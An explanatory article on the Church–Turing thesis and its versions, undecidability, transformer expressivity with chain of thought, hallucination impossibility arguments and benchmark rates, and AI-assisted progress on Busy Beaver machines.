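# Does the Church–Turing thesis limit what advanced AI can compute or predict?

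## What the Church–Turing thesis says, and its main versions

The Church–Turing thesis is a claim about what can be calculated step by step. The logicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed it independently in 1936. In Turing's version, whatever a person can work out by following exact rules, a Turing machine can work out too. A Turing machine is a very simple, idealised computer with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape. Almost every digital computer built since follows the same logical plan.

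The thesis often comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence because mathematicians have proved that Turing machines cannot solve certain problems. If nothing can compute more than a Turing machine can, then AI cannot solve those problems either, however advanced it becomes. This inference needs care because at least six different claims now go by the thesis's name, and Church and Turing made only one of them. The others are later claims about algorithms, speed and physics, and they range from almost universally accepted to probably false.

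### The clerk and the machine

In 1936 a "computer" was a clerk who did calculations by rote, and Church and Turing wanted an exact account of what such a clerk could do in principle. Logicians call the clerk's procedure an effective method, meaning a finite set of exact instructions that a person could follow with pencil and paper, given unlimited time and paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) adds that the method must reach its result in a finite number of steps and require no insight or ingenuity. One example is the truth-table test for whether a formula of simple logic is always true. The clerk writes out every combination of true and false for the formula's variables and checks that the formula is true in each row.

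Church and Turing were both working on the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, which the mathematician David Hilbert had made famous. The problem is to find an effective method for determining whether any given formula of first-order logic is provable. They suspected that no such method exists. To prove this, they needed a definition of "effective method" that covered every possible method, including ones nobody had thought of yet.

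Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, described a machine with a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. The machine is always in one of finitely many states and scans one square at a time. The state and the scanned symbol together determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. His first example uses four states to print 0, 1, 0, 1 for ever. It prints 0 and moves right, moves right again, prints 1 and moves right, then moves right and starts over. Turing also showed how to code any such machine's table of rules as a single whole number. He then designed a universal machine that reads another machine's coded table from its tape and produces the same output as that machine, much as a modern computer runs stored software.

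Turing argued that such machines can do everything a clerk can do by analysing how a clerk works. A clerk can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance, can shift attention only a limited distance along the paper, and changes at most one symbol in each elementary step. The clerk has a finite number of distinguishable states of mind, and the next action depends only on the current state and the symbols in view. If these assumptions hold, a machine can copy every step the clerk takes. The conclusion is the mathematical version of the thesis, that a Turing machine can compute every function that an effective method can compute.

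Church had started from the functions definable in his lambda calculus, a notation for calculating by repeated substitution. His definition looked quite different from Turing's, but Turing proved that the two cover the same functions. All later definitions have also turned out to be equivalent. Textbooks usually support the thesis by citing this agreement and the failure of every attempt to find a counterexample.

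Researchers disagree about whether the thesis can be proved. Turing thought that every argument for it ultimately rested on intuition. Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich published a derivation from axioms in 2008, which Gurevich still defends in *Basic interactive algorithms* (2025). Copeland and Shagrir side with Turing in *The Church-Turing Thesis* (2019). They accept that the thesis follows from such axioms, but argue that nobody has shown with mathematical rigour that the axioms capture everything that counts as calculation. The dispute matters little for AI, since neither side doubts that the mathematical version is true.

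### Why no program solves the halting problem

Most functions are uncomputable, meaning that no Turing machine computes them correctly on every input. Every machine has a finite rule table, so all the machines could be put in a numbered list. Georg Cantor had shown in the nineteenth century that there are far too many functions from whole numbers to 0 and 1 to fit in such a list, so most of them have no machine that computes them. This argument doesn't produce an interesting example of an uncomputable function, but the standard one is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given program ever stops on a given input.

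Suppose that some program H always answers this question correctly. We could then use H to build a second program, Q, which takes the text of any program P as input. Q first runs H to find out whether P would stop if given its own text. If H answers yes, Q loops forever. If H answers no, Q stops. So when Q is given its own text, it loops forever if H answers that Q will stop, and it stops if H answers that Q will never stop. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist. This is a diagonal argument, a proof that builds a case which does the opposite of whatever a supposed universal solver predicts for it.

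Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give essentially this proof and point out that it is not in Turing's paper, although many textbooks say it is. Turing designed his machines to run for ever, and he studied the problem of whether a given machine keeps printing digits without end. Stephen Kleene published the halting argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it fair to give Turing qualified credit, since nearly all the ideas are his.

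The halting problem is therefore undecidable. A family of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single program answers all of them correctly. The term describes the family as a whole, and individual questions in it can still be easy, since many programs clearly stop or clearly loop forever. Turing made the same observation about his own problem. He thought any particular stretch of its answers might be calculable, but no uniform process would produce them all, and going far enough would eventually require an essentially new method. This leaves considerable room for ingenuity by people or machines.

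### Polynomial time, P and NP

A computable problem can still take too long to solve in practice. The truth table for a formula with n variables has 2ⁿ rows. A computer that checks a billion rows a second would need about 37 years for 60 variables and about 40 trillion years for 100.

Complexity theorists count a problem as feasible if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the running time stays below some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian, July 2026) examines the reasoning behind this boundary. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can decide in polynomial time. The class NP contains those for which a machine can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. One NP problem is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables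 makes the formula true. Finding such an assignment may mean trying all 2ⁿ combinations for n variables, but checking a proposed one is quick. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP problem is whether every problem in NP is also in P. It was still open in July 2026, though most computer scientists assume that the two classes differ.

The idea that "feasible" means "polynomial" is called the Cobham–Edmonds thesis, after Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds, who each suggested it in 1965. Ladha and colleagues observe that it has received far less scrutiny than the Church–Turing thesis, and they collect the arguments for it. One argument is that if two procedures are feasible, then running one after the other should be feasible, and so should running the second at every step of the first. Adding or multiplying two polynomials gives another polynomial, whereas multiplying two running times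 of n² gives n⁴, which would exceed a stricter cut-off of n².

A second argument is that the choice of machine hardly matters. A machine with several tapes can recognise a palindrome of length n in about n steps, while a single-tape machine needs about n², so "quadratic time" means different things on different machines, though "polynomial time" does not. Even a random-access machine, the theorist's model of a real computer, is at most polynomially faster, because a Turing machine with several tapes can reproduce T of its steps in about T³ steps.

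An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time, but nobody would call it feasible. Ladha and colleagues answer this objection with the empirical observation that natural problems rarely keep needing such high powers of n once somebody has found any polynomial-time method. The first such method for factoring polynomials with integer coefficients took on the order of n⁸ steps, and the best now takes about n³. They call this a social phenomenon, which seems right, but it doesn't guarantee that the next problem will follow the same pattern.

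They also don't think that the whole case is conclusive. Most people would call computing the nth Fibonacci number feasible, since it takes only repeated addition. Yet the number of digits in the answer grows exponentially with the number of digits in n, so just writing it down takes exponential time. Membership of P also depends on the hardest inputs as they grow without limit. A problem outside P can therefore still be easy on the inputs that people actually have, which matters for any practical question about AI.

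### Six claims under one name

The extended Church–Turing thesis, here called the feasibility version, generalises the point about the choice of machine to every computer that anyone could reasonably build. Copeland and Shagrir distinguish six claims, including this one. Three are physical versions, which concern what physics allows and do not refer to clerks. The labels "modest" and "bold" in the table come from Piccinini's *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis* (2011).

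| Version | Statement | Status | Consequence for AI if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (mathematical version) | A Turing machine can compute every function that an idealised clerk can compute by an effective method. | Logicians almost all accept it. | No method that a clerk could follow solves the halting problem, even if an AI system invents the method. |
| Algorithmic | Every algorithm has a program in some language equivalent in power to a Turing machine. | Textbooks assume it; less secure than the original, because the idea of an algorithm keeps growing. | New kinds of algorithm may be faster, but they compute no new functions. |
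| Extended (feasibility version) | An ordinary computer, allowed random choices, can simulate any reasonable computer with at most a polynomial slowdown. | Probably false, because of quantum computers. | No new hardware makes an infeasible problem feasible. |
| Physical computation (modest) | Every function that a physical computing system computes is Turing-computable. | Open; no machine yet built violates it. | No AI system on any hardware computes an uncomputable function. |
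| Church–Turing–Deutsch–Wolfram (bold) | A Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system as accurately as anyone specifies. | Open; true randomness in nature may refute it. | A digital program could in principle simulate any finite system, brains included. |
| Total physical computability (total) | A Turing machine can calculate every aspect of any physical system's behaviour, as accurately as anyone specifies. | Open for the actual universe; false if a machine with an endless tape counts as a physical system. | No question about physical behaviour is beyond calculation in principle. |

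Of the physical versions, the total one entails the bold one, and the bold one entails the modest one, but the reverse entailments do not hold. A universal Turing machine shows how the bold version can hold while the total one fails. Another Turing machine can reproduce its every move, yet no program can determine, for every input, whether it will eventually stop. So a system can be perfectly simulable even though no program can answer certain questions about its long-run behaviour in general. Physicists have found model materials of this kind, in which the energy gap above the lowest state encodes the halting problem.

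The modest version can also survive the failure of the bold one. Suppose someone watches a lump of radioactive material and writes 1 for every second in which an atom decays and 0 for every other second. If decay is truly random and the record goes on forever, then with probability one no Turing machine generates that sequence, because the computable sequences are a vanishing fraction of all sequences. On some formulations this is enough to refute the bold version, even though nobody has computed anything. Piccinini separates the two versions because he holds that a process bears on the thesis only if a finite observer could use it to get the values of a function that the observer wants.

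The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* spells this out in six constraints. A user must be able to read the inputs and outputs without error, set the input, and repeat the run and get the same result. A rule that can be stated independently of the process must connect output to input. The device must be possible to build, and it must not break down before it finishes. The radioactive lump fails several of these constraints. Another well-known threat to the bold version is a wave equation that yields uncomputable results from computable starting conditions, but it does not look like a usable computer either.

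The modest version is the natural one to use when asking what an AI system could compute. The bold version applies to questions about simulating brains or weather, but it is only the claim that a suitable simulation exists. A forecaster also needs the right equations, the starting data and enough time to run the simulation.

The mathematical version is the weakest. The modest version entails it because a clerk with a pencil is a physical computing system, and the algorithmic version entails it because effective methods are algorithms. The mathematical version entails neither of them, because Turing's argument relied on the limits of human attention and memory, which a machine need not share. The extended version, in the form Andrew Yao gave it in 2003, covers every hardware device. It entails the modest version, because a Turing machine that simulates a device with little delay still simulates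 it. The converse does not hold, since a device could compute only what a Turing machine can but do so much faster. Quantum computers appear to break the extended version in this way. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) describes the extended version as widely conjectured to be false, but Copeland and Shagrir report that some computer scientists do not accept the quantum computer in question as a physically reasonable machine.

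Confidence in the physical versions has to come from physics, and the same 2026 paper points out that each physical theory has its own version, which may be true or false. Turing's student Robin Gandy noticed in 1980 that Newtonian mechanics, which sets no top speed for signals, allows machines that can compute things Turing's cannot. He argued that machines made of discrete parts and obeying fixed laws stay within Turing computability if their parts have a minimum size and no signal travels faster than light. Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018), in *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis*, reply that the argument fails and that the claim is an open empirical hypothesis. One difficulty is a group of hypothetical computers that would exploit the slowing of time near a black hole. Gurevich doubts that anyone has yet formulated the physical thesis convincingly, and he thinks that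 it cannot be true. However, nobody has built a counterexample to the modest version or come close.

### Theorems about Turing machines, and what the thesis adds

The halting theorem shows that no Turing machine can decide the halting problem for Turing machines. Extending this result to all effective methods requires the mathematical version of the thesis as an extra premise, and extending it to all physical computers requires the modest physical version. The theorem alone therefore doesn't establish a limit on all possible machines, though people often cite it as one. Turing treated "there is a general process" and "there is a machine" as equivalent throughout his proof, but he remarked that this usage was justified only if his definition of "computable" was.

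The thesis therefore extends these limits beyond Turing machines but is not their source. How secure the extended limits are depends on which version of the thesis is used. Building a hypercomputer, a hypothetical machine that computes something no Turing machine can, would refute the modest physical version but would not affect the halting theorem.

An AI system running on digital chips is a program that a Turing machine can run. It has finitely many parameters, each stored to finite precision, and the chip combines them by additions, multiplications and comparisons that a clerk could do on paper, very slowly. The theorems about Turing machines therefore apply to the system directly, without relying on the thesis, whether or not any physical version of the thesis is true. Training does not change this, because the training procedure is also a program.

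Many AI systems make random choices, and no deterministic program can reproduce true coin flips. Randomness may save time, but it does not make an uncomputable function computable. If a randomised program gives the correct value of a function more than half the time on every input, an ordinary program can compute the same function. It works through the possible sequences of flips until more than half of them, by probability, agree on an answer, which must be the correct one. An AI system can also receive inputs it did not compute, from people, sensors or laboratory equipment. If some outside source supplied the answers to the halting problem, a program could pass them on. Gurevich treats coin flips and quantum measurements in this way, as answers that an algorithm gets from outside. The physical versions of the thesis matter to AI here because they concern whether any source of answers to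 the halting problem could exist.

Real computers are also weaker than Turing machines because their memory is finite. This makes the halting problem decidable for any real computer that runs without outside input. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so if it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps, it has repeated a state and will loop for ever. A larger computer could therefore decide whether the machine halts by counting its steps. But for a single kilobyte of memory, 2ⁿ has about 2,500 digits, so the count could take far too long to finish even though the problem is computable.

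## What a language model can compute

Since a language model is a program, it cannot compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. In a single pass through its network, it can compute much less than a Turing machine. It can compute more if it writes out its reasoning, and if it can also store notes elsewhere, it can in principle compute whatever an ordinary computer can.

### One pass through the network

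Almost all large language models are transformers, neural networks that take in text as a series of tokens (words or fragments of words) and produce the next token. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) set out the calculation step by step in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vectors then go through a fixed number of layers.

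Each layer begins with attention, which moves information between positions. The network multiplies every vector by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. It scores the query at each position against the keys at that position and all earlier ones, then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. It averages the values using those weights and adds the result to the vector at that position. A small neural network then adjusts each vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to choose the next token.

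The number of layers stays the same however long the text is. A longer text requires more arithmetic in each layer, but the hardware can do most of it in parallel, so the number of sequential stages does not grow.

Theorists measure what a transformer can compute by comparing it with circuits of logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the yes-or-no problems that can be solved by circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates whose depth stays constant as the input gets longer, while the number of gates may grow polynomially. Depth is the longest path from an input to the output, and a majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that one pass of a transformer stays within TC⁰ if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length, which means roughly 20 bits per number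 for a million tokens.

Proofs of this kind replace each part of a layer with a small circuit. Averaging is the step that needs majority gates. Since the number of layers is fixed, stacking the circuits gives another circuit of fixed depth.

David Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) later extended this limit to transformers with far more numerical precision than is practical. If the precision stays fixed as the input grows, one pass can do no more than AC⁰ circuits, which are TC⁰ circuits without majority gates and provably cannot tell whether most of the bits in a long string are 1s. But transformers whose vectors get longer with the input can compute everything in TC⁰, including multiplying two long numbers and sorting a list.

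Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to parallelism. Problems in TC⁰ are those that enough processors working in parallel can solve in constant time, and engineers designed transformers to work this way because it makes training at a huge scale possible. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore expect any other architecture scaled up as far to have similar limits.

### Five cups and a long list of shuffles

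Suppose a prompt describes five coloured cups in a row, lists n shuffles that each specify where every cup moves, and asks for the final order. A person can work this out with almost no memory by tracking only the current order, which is one of 5! = 120 possibilities. But this method takes n steps, one after another.

Working in parallel is faster. Two consecutive shuffles are equivalent to a single shuffle, so a team could replace each pair of neighbouring shuffles with one and repeat. Each round halves the list, so 1,000 shuffles take 10 rounds and a million take 20. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A single pass could therefore handle lists of every length only if a cleverer method needed just a constant number of stages.

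A constant-depth method for tracking five or more cups probably doesn't exist, though one does exist for four or fewer, whose shuffles have a simpler structure. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking shuffles of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class that circuits of two-input gates can solve in logarithmic depth. A constant-depth method for five cups would therefore make TC⁰ equal to NC¹, which most complexity theorists think is false. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, or even that TC⁰ differs from P, a class thought to be much larger. Kolaitis and Sengupta listed the question of whether TC⁰ equals P as open in August 2026.

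This argument suggests that no fixed network works for lists of every length, but it doesn't show that a particular model fails on a particular list. A network with a hundred layers might be deep enough for the 20 rounds that a million shuffles need, if training found the right weights.

The difficulty disappears if the model writes down the order of the cups after each shuffle. Each new line depends only on the previous line and the next shuffle. Each of these has 120 possibilities, so a fixed table of 14,400 entries covers every case, and the model can look up the right entry in a single pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses partial results of this kind as the written steps. It also proves, more generally, that a transformer of fixed depth and precision that writes T steps can reproduce any circuit with T gates,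 however deep, as long as T grows only polynomially with the input length.

### Written steps, loops and outside memory

Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. The model adds each token it generates to its input before the next pass, so later passes can build on earlier ones. The table, which follows Kolaitis and Sengupta, shows how the model's computational power depends on the number of steps. The results assume logarithmic precision, and some also assume a simplified form of attention.

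| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Everything solvable in linear time, and nothing that needs more than about n² time |
| Polynomially many | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Everything that a Turing machine can compute |

The last two rows depend on showing that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine. The transformer has no tape, so each token it writes records one step of the machine, including the symbol written and the direction the head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the model adds up all the past moves to get the head's position. It then finds the most recent step at which the head was in the same place and reads off the symbol written there. Attention suits both operations because it can average over the whole history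 and pick out one matching entry. Kolaitis and Sengupta credit Jiang, Hahn and colleagues with a 2026 proof that covers softmax attention, the kind that working models use.

A language model that writes polynomially many steps can solve exactly the problems in P, the class usually counted as feasible. If P and NP differ, no such model can solve the hardest problems in NP on all inputs.

These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, as Merrill and Sabharwal warn in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). A trained model may therefore lack the abilities described here, but it will still have the restrictions, because no choice of weights removes them.

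More recent work studies ways to add computation without generating more text. A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports that such a model can do whatever a deterministic chain of thought can do, using as many rounds as the chain has steps. With about log n rounds, it can do more than a chain of thought with about log n steps. In the cups example, log n rounds are enough to combine all the shuffles in pairs, whereas log n written steps leave the model within TC⁰. Padding the input with blank tokens gives the network more room to work in parallel but no extra stages, so one pass with polynomially many blanks is still within TC⁰.

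Real models also have a limited context window, the amount of text they can take in at once, which rules out an unlimited chain of thought. Outside memory can work around this limit. The model serves as a Turing machine's rule table, and a file serves as its tape. At each step, a simple control program gives the model the current state and symbol, and the model returns the new symbol, the direction to move and the next state. Some universal Turing machines have only a couple of dozen rules, which easily fit in a prompt. If the file can grow without limit, the whole system is Turing-complete, meaning it can compute everything a Turing machine can.

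Running a program this way would be very unreliable. If the model misapplied a rule once in a million steps on average, a run of ten million steps would almost certainly go wrong. A model with a code tool can do much better by writing a program and having an ordinary processor execute it. The circuit limits on a single pass do little to restrict which problems such a system can solve. They matter more for answers that a model has to give immediately.

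### A very large finite machine

Without outside memory, a language model is a finite machine, like the real computers whose halting problem is decidable in principle. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of a million tokens. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), an article by the AI-testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports a window of that size for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Each of the million places can hold any of the 100,000 tokens, so there are (10⁵)^1,000,000, or 10^5,000,000, possible full contexts. Shorter contexts add very little to the total.

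If the system stops when its context window is full, every run ends within a million tokens, so the halting problem is trivial. A system could instead drop its oldest tokens and continue. If it always chooses the most probable next token, the same context always leads to the same next context. A run of more than about 10^5,000,000 steps must then have repeated a context and be in a loop, so counting steps is enough to determine whether the system ever stops, as it is for any finite computer.

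No computer could count that far, since even the number of atoms in the observable universe is only about 10⁸⁰. Many loops are much shorter, and a model stuck on one sentence is easy to spot, but a method guaranteed to work in every case seems out of reach. If the model chooses tokens at random, the observer has to ask how likely it is to stop. That probability is also computable in principle, because there are finitely many contexts.

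Adding a disk of fixed size increases the number of possible states, but that number is still finite. The halting problem is undecidable only if storage can keep growing, so the theorem strictly applies to an idealised version of any system people could build.

### Does a diagonal argument make hallucination inevitable?

Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucination. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use computability theory to argue that hallucination cannot be eliminated. They represent the truth as a function f that gives the one correct output for each input. They say a model hallucinates if it still gets at least one input wrong no matter how many examples of f it has trained on.

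The proof lists all the models in some class, at every stage of their training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It then defines f, which gives the correct answer to each input, so that the correct answer to s₀ differs from h₀'s answer, the correct answer to s₁ differs from h₁'s, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each sₙ must instead differ from the answers of all the models from h₀ to hₙ, every model is wrong infinitely often. For example, h₅ is wrong on s₅ and on every later input.

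This is a valid diagonal argument of the same kind as the halting proof. But it defines the correct answer to each question as something the listed models do not output, so its "truth" has nothing to do with facts about the world. The function f is also computable, because a program can run the relevant models on the input and then choose a different string. A machine outside the list can therefore get every answer right.

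The theorem rules out a single training procedure that can learn every computable function from examples. E. Mark Gold had already proved a result of this kind in 1967, as Papazov and Flammarion explain in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025). They also show that examples alone are enough for a learner to identify any function computable in polynomial time. If each example comes with a rough upper bound on how many steps the computation took, the learner can identify any function that a Turing machine computes. In both cases the learner makes only finitely many mistakes before it succeeds, though the result doesn't limit how many.

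Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their main theorem does not apply to a model that gets outside information, for example from a database or search engine, because the model then learns about f from something other than training examples. They also accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, although their formal definition counts "I don't know" as an error whenever it isn't the correct output.

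A more basic objection is that a model can fail on infinitely many questions and still almost never be wrong. A model that failed on every question longer than a billion words would fail on infinitely many questions, but nobody would notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that good enough training data and a suitable algorithm can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero, even though the model still fails on infinitely many questions. The paper concludes that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm. The result assumes nothing about how the truth is structured, so the amount of data required may be enormous. Still, it shows that the diagonal argument sets no lower limit on how often a model hallucinates.

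Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct, so a model can lower its rate by declining to answer instead of guessing. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

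The rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of all those it did not answer correctly, including those it declined. Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly, so a rate of 4% means that it got about 2 questions in 100 wrong and mostly declined the rest. The published scores for Opus 5.5 imply that it gave more correct answers than Argon, about 65 in 100, but also far more wrong ones, about 17 in 100.

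The theorem applies equally to all these models, so it cannot explain why some guess much more than others. A lookup table with 6,000 entries could answer all 6,000 questions the test had when it launched in November 2025, so uncomputability isn't the obstacle here. The models lack some of the facts, and they differ in how often they guess when they don't know an answer. Incentives probably explain some of the guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out that tests which reward correct answers without penalising wrong ones encourage AI companies to train models to attempt every question.

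The rate can also change quickly from one model to the next. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis found that it had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. On a revised version of the questions, it then rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

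## Busy Beaver machines: how far AI gets with the halting problem

No program solves the halting problem for every machine, but people and AI systems can still work out whether individual machines halt, starting with the smallest. The Busy Beaver problem orders machines by size, so it gives a fairly precise measure of how far anyone has got.

When started on a tape full of 0s, some Turing machines with n states and only the symbols 0 and 1 run forever, and the rest halt. The Busy Beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps that any of the halting machines takes. The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced it in 1962 as a simple example of an uncomputable function.

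Suppose a program could compute S(n) for every n. We could then test whether an n-state machine halts by running it for S(n) steps. If it is still running after that, it will never halt, because no n-state machine that halts takes more than S(n) steps. This test covers only machines that start on a blank tape, but for any program and input we can build a machine that first writes the input and then runs the program. The test would therefore solve the halting problem, which the diagonal argument rules out. An upper limit on S(n) would work just as well, so no computable function can stay above S(n) for every n.

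Each value of S(n) is still a whole number that somebody might find. By 1983 mathematicians had proved that the first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

### How volunteers settled the five-state machines

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. The next year Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted that nobody would ever prove this to be the maximum. Contributors to the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online project, proved it in 2024, and most of them have no academic post. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains how the proof works.

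A five-state machine has up to ten rules, one for each combination of state and symbol, which allows about 16.7 trillion rule tables. Most of them are redundant. The proof starts with an empty table, runs the machine until it reaches a missing rule, and creates a separate case for each way to fill it in. Rules that a machine never reaches create no extra cases, and machines that differ only in the names of their states count once. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

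The proof then passes each machine through a series of deciders, programs that each determine whether the machines in one family halt and may return "unknown" for the rest. Halting machines are easy to identify at this size, because a computer can run them until they halt. To prove that a machine never halts, most of the deciders look for a set of configurations (tape, head position and state) that includes the starting configuration but no halting one. Every step from a configuration in the set must also lead to a configuration in the set.

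All the deciders failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. The proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long.

A contributor known as mxdys put the whole argument into Coq (since renamed Rocq), a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Coq carries out the enumeration and runs the deciders itself, so a sceptic has to trust only Coq and a 121-line file containing the definitions and the theorem statement. People did all this without AI. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), the project's monthly newsletter, reports that in July 2026 Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate the proof into Lean, another proof assistant, except for two of the thirteen difficult machines. Translations of those two followed within two weeks.

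### Six states and the Antihydra machine

The six-state problem is far harder. In June 2025 mxdys found a six-state machine that halts after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. This number is a tower of powers, 2 to the 2 to the 2 and so on, whose height is the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. Nobody could run the machine to the end, so mxdys had to prove that it halts.

The project contributor Shawn Ligocki explains the jump from five states to six in a comment on *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Both record-holding machines repeatedly compute a function of a number and halt when a remainder has a particular value. The function is a multiplication in the five-state machine, and the extra state is enough to replace it with a function that builds towers of powers.

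Another six-state machine, Antihydra, is a problem for the opposite reason, since it almost certainly never halts but nobody can prove it. It generates a sequence that begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. After an even number, it multiplies by 3/2 to get the next one. After an odd number, it multiplies by 3, subtracts 1 and halves the result. Antihydra halts if the sequence so far ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

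The machine's progress can be tracked with a score that rises by 2 for each even number it produces and falls by 1 for each odd one. The machine halts if the score drops below zero. Odd and even numbers seem to appear about equally often, so the score tends to rise, and it has already passed a billion. If a coin toss decided whether each number was odd or even, the chance of the score ever falling one point below its current level would be about 0.618. Halting would require more than a billion such drops, and Blanchard and colleagues put the chance of that at roughly 1 in 10^224,394,394.

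The sequence isn't random, though, and similar coin-toss arguments have sometimes led people to expect a machine to halt when it provably doesn't. A proof looks difficult because the rule resembles the Collatz problem, a question about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones, which was still unsolved in October 2026. John Conway proved in 1972 that no program can answer every question of a generalised Collatz type. His theorem is about the whole family of questions, so it doesn't settle whether Antihydra's question has a proof.

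### What AI has added

The project keeps a list of the six-state machines that nobody has settled, counting machines with equivalent behaviour once. According to BusyBeaverWiki, the list had 1,314 machines on 29 January 2026, 999 on 31 August, 797 on 30 September and 608 on 30 October, the latest figure as of early November. It shrank by 315 machines in the first seven months and by 391 in the next two.

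AI accounts for some of this. The September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) describes the growing use of AI solvers as a large factor in that month's results, and BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* reports that AI has helped with a substantial portion of the undecided machines, especially the last thousand. Neither gives a figure, but the August issue of *TMBR* (2026) reports counts for mxdys, who used a language model that month to write proofs for 20 machines. Reviewers had confirmed two of those proofs when the issue came out. The model had also written 32 other proofs in Rocq and found settings for existing deciders that decided 10 more machines.

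On 8 September, the project still had to settle 60 machines with two states and five symbols. Contributors settled 22 of them in Lean using GPT-6 and the AI prover Aristotle, and mxdys posted a confirmation in Rocq on 3 November. In a related problem about a small programming language called Fractran, Claude Opus 4.6 proved in March that all 140 remaining programs of one size never halt.

AI can also make progress on a machine without settling whether it halts. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, applied a Google DeepMind system to the 1,094 six-state machines on the list at the end of June. The system runs a machine for five million steps and groups tapes that have the same pattern. A language model then writes a short program to predict how each tape in a group turns into the next, and tests and corrects the program.

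Testing matters for Antihydra, for example, because a rule drawn only from the observed run leaves out the case where the machine halts. The machine never came close to halting in that run. The model can find the missing case by starting the machine on tapes it chooses. Once a rule has passed every test, AI agents try to prove it in Lean.

The system found and proved an exact set of Collatz-like rules for each of 11 machines that nobody had analysed before. Each machine halts if and only if its rules lead to a particular kind of number. It is still unknown whether they do in all 11 cases, and these arithmetic questions may be no easier to answer than the original halting questions.

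### A machine that set theory cannot settle

All these results are proofs, and a proof has to start from axioms. The standard axioms are those of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF. Mathematicians usually add the axiom of choice, but that doesn't change which machines the theory can prove never halt.

Kurt Gödel's two incompleteness theorems apply to any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check. By the first theorem, some statements in such a system can be neither proved nor refuted. The halting problem suggests why. If ZF correctly settled whether each machine halts, a program could search ZF proofs until it found the one about a given machine, and so solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

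By the second theorem, such a system cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel's method produces a sentence G that amounts to "ZF does not prove G". If ZF proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that G is false, which would make ZF inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, it does not prove G, which means G is true. ZF is strong enough to carry out this argument, so it proves "if ZF is consistent, then G". If ZF also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

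This gives a specific machine for which ZF cannot settle whether it halts. It goes through every possible ZF proof in turn and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF cannot prove this, because that would prove ZF's own consistency. ZF also cannot prove that the machine halts, unless ZF proves something false.

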